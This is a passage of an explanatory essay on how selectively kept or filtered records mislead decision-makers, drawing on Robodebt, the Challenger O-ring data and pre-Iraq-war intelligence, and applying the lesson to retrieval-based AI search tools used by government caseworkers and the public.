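# How selective records have misled officials and courts, and what follows for AI systems that search records

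## Records, the officials who rely on them, and AI systems that search them

A welfare official decides that a claimant owes the agency money without having seen the tribunal rulings that reject the agency's method of calculating such debts. An AI search tool gives a colleague the same answer because nobody added those rulings to the documents it searches.

A selective record is a set of records in which an item's chance of inclusion depends on its content. An official or an AI system relying on such a set can reach a wrong conclusion even if every document in it is genuine and correct, with little in the documents to suggest the error. Something close to this happened in Australia with the Robodebt scheme, which billed welfare recipients for debts calculated from averaged income. Tribunal rulings against the scheme stayed inside the department that had lost the cases.

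Officials and judges depend on other people's records because they almost never witness the events they decide about. A caseworker was not there when the claimant lost the job, and a minister cannot question an informant in another country. An appeal judge in the United States works from the trial court's file and usually hears no witnesses. An official with a queue of claims also has little time to look beyond the manual and the file. Officials have to explain why they depart from the manual but usually don't have to explain why they follow it, so they have no particular reason to look for a ruling that it leaves out.

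The body that keeps the records often has a stake in the decision. A welfare department, for example, writes the debt policy, defends it at the tribunal, receives the tribunal's rulings and writes the guidance that its staff follow.

### Five points at which a record can drop out

A record can fail to reach a decision-maker because it was never written, not kept, not published or shared, summarised without its caveats, or not found. A legal objection to a debt policy, for example, could be lost in any of these ways.

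Suppose a department's lawyer thinks a policy is unlawful. The lawyer may mention this in a meeting and send no memo, leaving nothing to find later. If the lawyer does send a memo, the department may delete it, perhaps deliberately or because a retention period ran out, or it may keep the memo and show it to nobody outside the legal team. Tribunal rulings can also go unseen by outsiders, because the tribunal sends its decision to the claimant and the department, the claimant has no reason to pass it to strangers, and the department files it.

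Summaries do a different kind of damage by leaving out caveats, the stated doubts, limits or dissents attached to a claim. These are the parts of a long document most easily lost in a one-page brief. For example, advice that the method is lawful if staff check the income figures with employers becomes advice that the method is lawful. The official who reads the brief has received a version of the record but is worse off than with no record.

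An official can miss even a complete and public ruling by searching for "averaged income" when the tribunal wrote "apportionment of earnings". Of the five failures, this is the only one the official could fix alone, by searching again in other words. The others need somebody else to write, keep, release or restore something, and that person may not want to.

### Public bodies that now use AI search tools

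Some officials now use tools that search documents for them and draft answers to their questions. In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a non-profit that builds technology for public services, announced that it was designing and piloting tools for benefit caseworkers in the United States with the AI company Anthropic, beginning with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). One of them, the SNAP Policy Navigator, answers narrow policy questions for caseworkers while they are dealing with clients. According to Government Executive (2026), it draws on "federal regulations, state manual selections, official policy directives and other documents". Somebody has to choose which parts of the state manuals to include. Decisions in which claimants won an appeal against the agency would be included only if they count as "other documents".

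There are good reasons to want such a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot for benefit caseworkers. Accuracy rose by 40% on average, and most in the hardest cases, although use of the chatbot tended to decline. Demand will probably grow. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that SNAP and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks next year, and that states are handing some of the extra work to AI.

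Judges have been slower to use AI. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. Of the judges who replied, 38.4% had used the AI research functions of Westlaw, a commercial legal database, but only 13.4% used them weekly or daily. About 30% said they used AI for legal research. About half (51%) said they did not use AI in their work, though fifteen of them had reported using an AI tool a few questions earlier. These figures are rough because fewer than one in four judges replied.

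One judge in the survey described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist. Judges rightly worry about invented cases. Looking up the citations will catch them, but it will not reveal a real ruling that the answer left out.

The largest example in Britain, GOV.UK Chat, answers the public's questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government business from the pages of GOV.UK, the government's website. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) by the Government Digital Service, which built the tool. It launched on 14 May 2026 as an opt-in feature of the GOV.UK app, which then had 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). An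 archived government *Site map* of public-sector AI tools from July 2026 also lists Ask HMRC Online and an Asylum Policy Search. Cruz Degante's *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026) describes a portal he designed for the Mexican state of Tlaxcala that answers citizens' questions from 1,143 official procedures, and compares it with similar services in Portugal and Buenos Aires.

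### How such a tool produces an answer

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system retrieves documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) dates the method to 2020 and explains its appeal. A language model working alone answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date and comes without sources. Retrieval gives the model current text to write from and cite, and the operator can update the documents without retraining the model.

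The Government Digital Service has published enough about GOV.UK Chat to follow a question through it.

An AI system searches a document store, the set of documents that someone has chosen for it in advance. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, and the Government Digital Service's official transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), puts GOV.UK Chat's store at about 100,000 of them, or roughly one in seven. The filter's main purpose is to keep out personal data, so it removes whole documents of the types likely to contain any. It also removes content that the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot.

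Three of the five losses have already happened by this stage. A document that nobody wrote, kept or published cannot enter the store, and no later step can recover it. The Government Digital Service, which built the tool, writes in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that it "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK" by departments. The filter then leaves out some published documents, which amounts to a second round of not sharing. The tax-practice website Ross Martin, in *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*, warns advisers that the tool does not draw on the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority. HMRC publishes these manuals, which explain to its staff how to apply tax law.

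Whether GOV.UK Chat uses benefit rulings is harder to settle. GOV.UK publishes the decisions of the Upper Tribunal chamber that hears benefit appeals, many of them against the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions. Its *Document type* page for these rulings counts 2,094 and classes them as "decisions", whereas GOV.UK Chat uses only "guidance", according to its official description, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). The transparency record mentions a separate paper on the filter but does not itself list the document types that pass. A filter for personal data would be expected to remove rulings about named or closely described individuals. If it does, the reason is a decent one, but the effect on a claimant's answer is the same as if someone had excluded the rulings deliberately.

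The team entered "N/A" in the transparency record's field for the completeness and representativeness of the data. They may simply have thought the field didn't apply, since it is under the heading of development data and they trained no model. But they gave the size of the store in detail in the same part of the form, and could have said there what it lacks.

Next, software splits each page into passages. Short passages match questions more precisely than whole pages, but splitting can separate a rule from its exception, or a claim from a caveat in the page's last paragraph, before any model has summarised anything. As a precaution, the software described in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) splits pages at their headings and keeps the headings attached to each passage. It turns the 100,000 pages into about 700,000 passages. In Tlaxcala, Cruz Degante avoided the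 problem by leaving each procedure whole, which is practical when a record has eleven short fields but much less so for a forty-page ruling.

An embedding model then converts every passage into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the Tlaxcala system, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists make up the index. Oche and colleagues explain that a search for "financial earnings" can therefore find a passage about "quarterly revenue". Similarly, the official who typed "averaged income" has a fair chance of finding the ruling on "apportionment of earnings".

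The retriever is the part of the system that picks the documents judged most relevant to a question. It turns the question into a list of numbers too, multiplies that list by each passage's list position by position, adds up the products, and ranks the passages by the total. At this scale, it uses a shortcut that avoids comparing the question with every passage. Many systems then re-rank the top candidates. GOV.UK Chat does so with weights based partly on document type, which its designers set to bring up more current and relevant pages. A passage that answers the question can still fall below the cutoff if its document type has a low weight.

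Only a few passages go forward. Oche and colleagues give three to five as typical. In a store of 700,000 passages, five would be one in 140,000. Their formula for the original version of the method shows what happens to the others:

P(y | x) = Σ P_ret(z | x) × P_gen(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage. P_ret is the weight that the retriever gives the passage, P_gen is the probability that the language model writes y when given that passage, and the sum runs over the K passages retrieved. Every other passage has a weight of zero. Current tools usually give the model all the retrieved passages together, so the sum no longer describes them exactly, but a ruling ranked just below the cut still adds nothing to the answer, just as if it had never been in the store.

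Small changes can make a search miss a record that is in the store. Cruz Degante tested the Tlaxcala search on 130 questions that the catalogue could answer, and the correct procedure came first for 119 of them. When he added 924 short telephone-directory entries to the same index, the figure fell to 111, because the entries crowded out procedures from offices with the same acronyms. The wording of a question also matters. Opening a query with "I am a woman and I want to register my trademark" tended to shift the results towards welfare programmes. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (2026), from the Department for Business and Trade, gives an example involving external AI tools that search GOV.UK. The main page on registering a company was up to date, but a tool working through a narrower query in several steps took its information from an abandoned page that happened to mention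 "charity". Searching in several steps gives a system more chances to find records in the store, but doesn't help with records outside it.

Finally, the generator, a language model, receives the question and the selected passages and writes a reply with links to the pages used. Caveats can disappear here because a short answer has no room for them. GOV.UK Chat's operators also instruct the model to ignore what it learned in training. This is a sensible guard against made-up claims, but it also removes the last way a well-known ruling missing from the store could reach the answer.

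The checks that follow compare the answer with the stored pages. Reviewers ask whether a reply keeps to the retrieved text and whether its facts agree with GOV.UK. Links let the user check the answer against those same pages. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* records a rise in accuracy from 76% to 90%, measured against published GOV.UK guidance. By that measure, if the guidance on a debt leaves out a ruling, an answer that also leaves it out can score as fully accurate. The builders want the tool to give a partial answer, or none, where guidance is thin, but long guidance written entirely from the department's side would not look thin.

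## When a set of records misleads although every item in it is true

Suppose a tribunal has ruled on a department's debt policy 100 times, sometimes for the department and sometimes against it, and an official reads only the rulings the department put in its manual. Those rulings are a selective record if rulings for the policy were more or less likely to be included than rulings against it.

The general definition groups all the records that bear on a question by the answer they support. Each group's pass rate is the share of its records that reach the person deciding. The set that person receives is selective if the groups have different pass rates.

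The definition applies to one question at a time. The same manual could give a fair sample of rulings on late appeals and a badly skewed sample of rulings on averaged income. The result also depends on the starting pool. A pool of only existing documents misses an objection that a lawyer raised in a meeting but never put in a memo, so the pool also has to include things that somebody could have recorded but didn't. These are hard to count.

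A set of records can be selective even if nobody chose which ones to keep. If a department stores the files on appeals it lost in one building and a flood destroys them, the surviving files will leave out those losses.

### Other faults in a set of records

An investigator can sometimes catch a forged record by examining the document itself, for example by noticing the signature of someone who had already retired. That doesn't work on a selective record, because every document in it may be genuine.

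When records are lost at random, each is equally likely to survive. If a clerk mislays half of 40 supporting and 60 opposing rulings at random, about 20 and 30 remain, still a ratio of about two to three. An official who reads them knows less but has no reason to lean the wrong way. Random loss can still do serious harm when one record, such as a higher court's judgment, matters far more than the others.

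A body that keeps a whole file secret leaves outsiders aware that they lack information, but one that releases only the favourable part gives them a selective record. A record can also be selective without any secrecy, for example when an official never visits the public website where the missing rulings are published.

An out-of-date record was right when it was written, and a newer version will fix it. Delays in updating can also be selective, for example if a department updates its manual within a week of winning a case but takes a year after losing one.

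Filtering for relevance is the hardest to separate from selection, because every brief and every document store leaves out nearly everything. A brief on benefit debts can safely omit parking fines. A filter becomes a problem when it removes relevant records and removes more of them from one side than the other. A rule that admits "guidance" and excludes "decisions" can do this while seeming neutral, because it mentions only the type of document. The department writes the guidance and the tribunal writes the decisions, so the guidance will probably favour the department more often.

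### How pass rates change the balance

Let F be the number of records that support a claim and A the number that oppose it, with pass rates p_F and p_A. On average the reader sees F × p_F supporting records and A × p_A opposing ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

supporting seen / opposing seen = (F / A) × (p_F / p_A)

The first factor is the true ratio and the second is the distortion. If the pass rates are equal, the distortion is 1 and the reader sees the true ratio, apart from chance variation.

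Suppose 40 of 100 records support a claim and 60 oppose it. If 90% of the supporting records reach the reader but only 30% of the opposing ones do, the reader sees 36 for and 18 against. Supporting records are three times as likely to get through, so the true ratio of two to three becomes two to one. The minority position looks like a large majority, even though the reader has read 54 of the 100 records.

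Reading more records does not help if they were selected in the same way. The table shows what happens as the pool grows. Its last column gives the usual 95% range a reader would calculate for the share of supporting records if they mistook the set for a random sample.

| Records in the pool | Seen, for and against | Reader's estimate of the share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 and 18 | 54% to 79% |
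| 1,000 | 360 and 180 | 63% to 71% |
| 10,000 | 3,600 and 1,800 | 65% to 68% |

The true share is 40% in every row. Adding records narrows the range around the wrong figure, so the reader becomes more confident but no closer to the truth. The same happens when the operator of an AI system enlarges its document store without changing how documents get in.

A reader who knows the pass rates can correct the error by dividing each count by its rate. In the example, 36 / 0.9 is 40 and 18 / 0.3 is 60. A reader who knows only that supporting records are three times as likely to get through can still find the true ratio by dividing the apparent ratio, 2, by 3 to get 2/3.

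A reader cannot work out the pass rates from the records themselves. The reader would see the same 36 supporting and 18 opposing records if nothing were missing, or if 36 of 40 supporting records and 18 of 180 opposing ones had got through. The pass rates have to come from another source, such as the tribunal's own count of the appeals it has decided. Without such a figure, a reader may suspect that adverse rulings are missing but cannot say how many.

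Even knowing the pass rates may not be enough. If each of the 60 opposing records has only a 1% chance of getting through, the reader will more often than not see none of them and have nothing to scale up. The formula also treats every record as equally important, which is wrong in law. One binding judgment can settle a question no matter how many tribunal rulings point the other way, so if that judgment is missing, the ratio among the remaining records hardly matters.

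### Why nobody has to intend it

Small losses compound across the five points at which a record can drop out. Suppose that supporting records always survive and that adverse records have a 0.8 chance of surviving each point. About a third of the adverse records arrive, since 0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33. That is a distortion of roughly three to one, as in the invented example. A manager who checked any one point would find that four out of five adverse records got through, and might reasonably not be concerned.

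Haste and habit can also make a selection of true records misleading. Edward Tufte writes in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, a study of how people present evidence, that the selection of data can determine a decision whether the selection is "partisan, hurried, haphazard, uninformed, thoughtful, wise". His main example is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where the selection seems to have been mostly hurried, and it weakened the case of the people who made it.

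### The Challenger launch

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch. The forecast was 26 to 29°F, and the engineers did not want to fly with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

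The engineers had argued their case by telephone, using 13 charts put together in a few hours and faxed to NASA. One chart listed earlier flights with damaged O-rings but gave no temperatures. Another listed O-ring temperatures for four test motors that Thiokol had fired on the ground, two flights and the forecast for Challenger, according to *Telecon Meeting*, an account by Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers.

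The table included only two of the 24 flights flown by then. On both, hot gas had got past the first O-ring, a fault engineers call blow-by. The O-rings were at 53°F on one flight and 75°F on the other. Somebody on the call mentioned the warmer flight, and it became the main argument against the engineers, because blow-by on a warm day suggested that cold was not the cause.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later looked at all 24 flights. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Tufte's table of the same flights lists the condition of one of those 20 as unknown because its rocket casings sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights with known results would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1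 in 253.

Taken alone, the seven damaged flights make damage look almost as common in warm weather as in cold, since four took place at 53 to 63°F and three at 70 to 75°F. All seven records are accurate, but they leave out the 16 flights known to have had no damage, every one of them at 66°F or above. In the formula, undamaged flights had a pass rate of zero, and no calculation on the damaged flights could have recovered the missing records. Someone had to ask how many flights had no damage, and at what temperatures.

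In 1989, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the risk NASA could have seen in the full flight record. In the introduction to their article, which Cherry reprints in the university handout *Challenger*, they argue that the most important question was the probability of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. That was their figure for the forecast, slightly above the 26 to 29°F in other accounts. They fitted a statistical model to the 23 flights with known results and put the probability at 13% or more. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. These figures are rough because the coldest flight in the data was 22 degrees warmer than the forecast, but a risk of about one in eight would still have been hard to dismiss as inconclusive.

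Nobody appears to have hidden the undamaged flights. After the 53°F flight in January 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, had asked Thiokol to "recap all incidents of O-ring erosion" for the next flight review. The request was sensible, and the right response was a list of damaged flights. Such a list shows what has gone wrong before, but it cannot show whether cold makes damage more likely without the undamaged flights for comparison.

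The engineers had so little time that they reused some charts from earlier presentations. Tufte notes that the damage list was typewritten, whereas the engineers wrote that night's new charts by hand. By Boisjoly's account, the chart of their main concerns came straight from a briefing at NASA headquarters the previous August.

NASA's system for tracking faults was selective in another way. The commission found that it kept following only anomalies that fell outside earlier experience. A problem such as a seal that kept getting burned could therefore drop out of the system because it had happened before, even though the repeated damage was a reason to keep tracking it.

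### What the engineers knew and could have shown

The commission's report contains a well-known chart of damage against temperature for the seven damaged flights alone. Tufte points out that two members of the commission's staff drew it after the accident, to illustrate the reasoning they thought the managers had followed. Boisjoly's list of the charts supports Tufte, since it includes no such plot, so the people on the call had even less information than the chart suggests. Textbooks nevertheless often present it as the chart that misled NASA, and Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, in the introduction that Cherry reprints, also say it played an important role in the discussion that night.

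Tufte blames the engineers for this. He thinks they had the right theory but failed to display the evidence for it, and that a table or plot of all 24 flights would have made the danger clear.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) reply that the engineers could not have drawn that plot, because they knew the O-ring temperatures of only two flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches, along with other data, but received none of it. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough. On the January 1985 flight, the air was at 64°F but the O-rings were at an estimated 53°F, because the rocket had been standing in the cold. If this account is right, most of the flight record was missing long before anyone made charts, because nobody had worked out the O-ring temperatures or given the engineers the readings they needed to do so.

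Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and his earlier testimony differs a little. When he described the call to the commission in 1986, he said he had been trying since October to get resilience data, which measure how well a ring springs back. This neither contradicts nor confirms the later account. The commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had carefully analyzed the flight history, and that doing so would have revealed the link with temperature. NASA presumably had weather readings for its own launches, so the failure was not Thiokol's alone.

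Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing up air and O-ring temperatures, but they are probably wrong about this. Tufte's table has four flights at 63°F or below and 20 at 66°F or above, the same division the commission gives for O-ring temperatures.

Their other objection to his plot is stronger. Tufte scored each flight for all damage, including erosion, where hot gas wears away part of a ring. The engineers were worried mainly about blow-by, which meant that a ring had failed to seal in time. Tufte's own table records blow-by in these joints on only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Blow-by was more frequent in the cold, occurring on one of the four cold flights and one of the 19 warm flights with known results. But at least one of the two would fall among the four coldest flights by chance about a third of the time. A complete record of blow-by alone would therefore have been much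 less persuasive than a complete record of all damage.

The engineers did have other reasons to fear the cold. The blow-by at 53°F had blackened the grease over a much longer stretch of the joint than the blow-by at 75°F. Thiokol had also squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, to see whether the ring would spring back and keep touching both. At 100°F it never lost contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

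NASA asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, and he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the commission that the company had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening he was trying to prove that one would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Under the usual rule, having temperatures for only two of 24 flights would have been a reason to wait, but because the engineers now had to prove the danger, the missing data counted in favor of launching.

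## Unreviewed reports and missing doubts before the Iraq war

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Its leaders had argued that Saddam Hussein's government held chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding a nuclear programme and had ties to al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme, and later inquiries found no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together on an attack.

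Both claims relied on selective records. On al-Qaeda, a few Pentagon officials took their own reading of the reports to the White House, bypassing the analysts whose job was to check them. On weapons, the reports went through the analysts, but as the assessments got shorter and reached more people, they left out the doubts that some analysts had recorded.

When an informant makes a claim, an intelligence officer usually records it in a raw report. Analysts then compare the report with other sources, ask how the informant could know, and put the claims they find credible into a finished assessment. On the most important questions, the American intelligence agencies agree on a joint text called a National Intelligence Estimate, in which an agency that disagrees can record its dissent. The president also receives a short daily paper, the President's Daily Brief. Stovepiping means passing raw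 reports straight to decision-makers without the usual check by analysts.

### Three officials and one briefing

Douglas Feith ran the Pentagon's policy office, which advises the defense secretary on strategy, from July 2001 to August 2005. The office used intelligence from the intelligence agencies but was not one of them. The Office of Special Plans, a name critics often used for the policy office's work on Iraq, was only one of its units and had no part in the briefings on al-Qaeda. The Pentagon's Inspector General, who criticised the briefings, agreed.

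Three people wrote the briefings, according to *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), a formal reply to the Inspector General from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, signed by Feith's successor, Eric Edelman. One was the last member of the Policy Counter Terrorism Evaluation Group, a team of at most two people that Feith had set up after 11 September to study terrorist networks. Another was a career analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to a separate unit, the Policy Support Office. The third worked directly for Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense.

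The DIA analyst had begun on her own early in 2002, when she came across a 1998 CIA report that mentioned Iraqi training for Osama bin Laden. She obtained the documents behind it and urged colleagues in military intelligence to circulate them to all the agencies. By her account, a senior analyst on the Joint Staff replied that this "would be playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". Nothing seems to have come of her request.

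In July 2002 Wolfowitz told his assistant to prepare a briefing for Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary. Many analysts assumed that Iraq's secular rulers were unlikely to cooperate with religious extremists, and Wolfowitz wanted to see how the reports looked without that assumption. Rumsfeld saw the briefing on 8 August and sent the team to George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. In September they presented it at the White House to Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff. The slides changed between presentations.

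| | Rumsfeld, 8 August | Tenet, 15 August | Hadley and Libby, 16 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi coordination with al-Qaeda on 11 September | "One indication of" it | "One possible indication of" it | "Some indications of possible" coordination |
| Slide on "fundamental problems" in the agencies' work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate slide on an alleged meeting in Prague | No | No | Yes |

*Report of an Inquiry into the Alternative Analysis* (Levin, 2004) counts more than 35 differences between the three versions, from single words to whole slides. Democratic staff did the counting for Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Levin accepted that some of the changes may have come from work still in progress, but he did not think this explained all of them.

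Czech intelligence had reported that Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers, met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague in April 2001. According to the policy office itself, all three versions listed the alleged meeting in a summary of "known" contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. CIA analysts had written in June 2002 that "we have not verified his travels", a sentence that Senator Levin's office published after the CIA declassified it.

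Tenet told the briefers that their work was useful, but he later told investigators that he had only wanted to end the meeting politely. He then passed the matter to the analysts, and on 20 August two of the briefers joined them at the CIA to debate it. The agencies' analysts had disagreed with more than half of the 26 points they found in the memo behind the briefing, according to the Inspector General's testimony in CQ Transcriptions' *Sen. Carl Levin Holds a Hearing* (2007). After the meeting, the analysts made some changes to their own report and offered to put the remaining disagreements in footnotes. The briefers declined because they were working for a policy office and did not think they should write footnotes in an intelligence paper.

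Four weeks later Hadley and Libby received the briefing without the analysts' objections. Tenet did not learn of that meeting until 2004.

### Lawful, authorised and "inappropriate"

In February 2007, Thomas Gimble, the acting Inspector General, published his finding that the policy office had produced and circulated "alternative intelligence assessments" that partly contradicted the agencies' consensus. In his summary, quoted in Miles (2007), *IG Report*, he described this as "not illegal or unauthorized" but "inappropriate", because the assessments did not clearly show where they departed from the consensus.

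Gimble told the senators that he had not judged which side was right about Iraq and al-Qaeda. His complaint was that presenters who know that the experts reject much of their material should tell their audience so. According to Levin (2007), in *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing*, Gimble made no recommendations because he thought that relations between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already changed enough to make a repeat much less likely.

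Edelman rejected nearly all of this. Wolfowitz and Rumsfeld had ordered the work and had the legal power to do so, and he asked what rule made it inappropriate. He also denied that the briefing was an intelligence assessment. He said that every version was marked "draft", that Feith had opened the meeting with Tenet by calling it only one way of looking at the reports, and that everyone present knew the team was criticising the agencies. Hadley and Libby already had the agencies' own papers, so nobody had withheld the agencies' views from them. He argued that if policy staff had instead asked the agencies for a different judgment, critics would have accused them of putting pressure on analysts.

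Edelman also pointed to Tenet's own statements to Congress, which he thought were at least as bold as the briefing. In October 2002 Tenet wrote of "solid reporting of senior level contacts" between Iraq and al-Qaeda going back a decade. In February 2003 he testified that Iraq had trained two al-Qaeda associates in poisons and gases.

Feith argued in a newspaper article, *It was right to ask tough questions about CIA*, that CIA analysts were leaving out reports that conflicted with their theory, and that his staff wanted those reports put back. He wrote that the briefing naturally differed from the consensus because it was a critique of it. He cited the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), in which senators of both parties agreed that the policy staff's questions had "actually improved" the CIA's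 work. Some analysts told the committee that the questions had led them to reports they had overlooked.

Part of this defence is strong. Gimble never interviewed Hadley, so he had little evidence of what Hadley had understood. If the Joint Staff analyst really refused to circulate a report because it would help Wolfowitz, that is a clear case of selection by content on the agencies' side. The briefing was also only partly "stovepiping", because the analysts had seen the underlying reports and Tenet had seen a version of the briefing before the White House did.

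The weaker part concerns the 16 September briefing. After the first briefing, Wolfowitz had written that the aim was "to scrub one another's arguments". The team then dropped the slide criticising the agencies from the version for Tenet, who could have answered it, and restored it for an audience that included nobody from the agencies. Feith said the slide's critical tone might have distracted Tenet's meeting from the substance. The staff had put the main criticism to the analysts on 20 August, but the 16 September briefing left out the analysts' answers. In the terms of the earlier formula, the objections had a pass rate of zero in that briefing, whatever Hadley and Libby had read elsewhere. Printing a rebuttal alongside a claim is not hard. The Washington Times (2007) noted that Gimble did so himself, by including Edelman's objections in an appendix to the Inspector General's report.

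Analysts who throw out unreliable reports are also filtering, and they can do it unfairly by calling a report unreliable because they dislike what it says. But someone still has to remove unreliable reports. In October 2003 Feith sent the Senate a summary of the evidence that included reports "from a well placed source". Levin found that the CIA had asked Feith to delete those words because the information came through a foreign service that had never met the source and had relied on two unidentified go-betweens. The reports put bin Laden at his farm in Sudan in July 1996, two months after he had left the country. Feith deleted the phrase but pointed readers to a paragraph describing the source's "very close access".

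Doubts could be lost just as easily in the agencies' own channel. Tenet's testimony about poisons and gases came from a captured al-Qaeda trainer, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi. DIA analysts had written in February 2002 that al-Libi was probably misleading his interrogators, but a year later Tenet told senators that the claim had "a solid foundation of intelligence". Al-Libi took it back in 2004.

### Aluminium tubes

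In March 2005 the WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President Bush and chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that claims that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme had depended mostly on its attempt to buy aluminium tubes. In 2001 Iraq was seeking up to 60,000 of them, made of a strong alloy. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs.

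The government's centrifuge experts, who worked for the Energy Department, disagreed with the CIA that the tubes were for centrifuges. The tubes had the same diameter and alloy as those in an artillery rocket that Iraq already made, and their walls were thicker than a good centrifuge would need. Within days of the CIA's first report to senior officials in April 2001, the Energy Department circulated its own view that the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons. Army specialists sided with the CIA because they mistakenly thought the tubes were a poor fit for rockets.

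So the disagreement was in writing 18 months before the National Intelligence Estimate of 1 October 2002. The agencies wrote that estimate in about three weeks, after senators asked for one before voting on war, and they included the dissent. Most agencies judged the tubes to be evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Energy Department thought the tubes probably were not for centrifuges, although it agreed on other grounds that the programme was under way. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the majority's view of the tubes and the conclusion that the programme was under way, and wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case".

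Three days later the CIA published a paper for the public, drawn from the same material. According to the paper, most specialists believed that the tubes were for centrifuges and "some" believed that they were for conventional weapons. This count of opinions was accurate, but the paper did not mention that "some" included the department that employed the centrifuge experts, so a reader would naturally have sided with the majority. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had already said on television in September that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

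The public paper left out other doubts entirely. In the classified estimate, the passage on chemical weapons began "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile" and said that Saddam probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes. The public paper kept an estimate of a few hundred tonnes but dropped the opening clause. It also omitted the Air Force intelligence chief's objection, included in the classified text, to the claim that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

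The senators on the intelligence committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. They also found fault with the classified version. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) quotes their finding that its main judgments were "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Including all the caveats would have made the estimate more honest, but would not have corrected those judgments.

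Something similar happened in Britain, where the government published a dossier in September 2002. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make clear the limits of the intelligence behind it. The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, but it omitted that this probably meant short-range battlefield munitions. The review also describes a case that combined missing doubts with an unreviewed report. Experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff complained that the draft dossier was too certain about Iraqi production of chemical agents. Their superiors told them that a new, very secret report settled the point, but would not let them see it. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew that report in 2003 because it no longer trusted the source.

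### One source counted many times

In a heading, the estimate stated that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological agents. Nearly all the evidence came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed his statements to the DIA, which issued almost 100 reports based on them between early 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let American officers interview him, though one American official met him briefly in 2000 and came away with doubts.

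The WMD Commission found that the DIA had not even tried to check whether the source known as Curveball was telling the truth. Analysts discounted the warnings that came before the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, which were more about his unstable behaviour than his honesty. Readers of the estimate could not tell how much it depended on him. More warnings followed, some from the Germans. The CIA could not question him until 2004, and then declared him a fabricator. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

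A hundred reports look like a great deal of evidence. To see why they were not, suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the mobile laboratories exist, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a witness is three times as likely to describe such a laboratory if it exists as if it doesn't. Each independent witness then multiplies the odds by 3:

odds after k independent witnesses = (1/4) × 3^k

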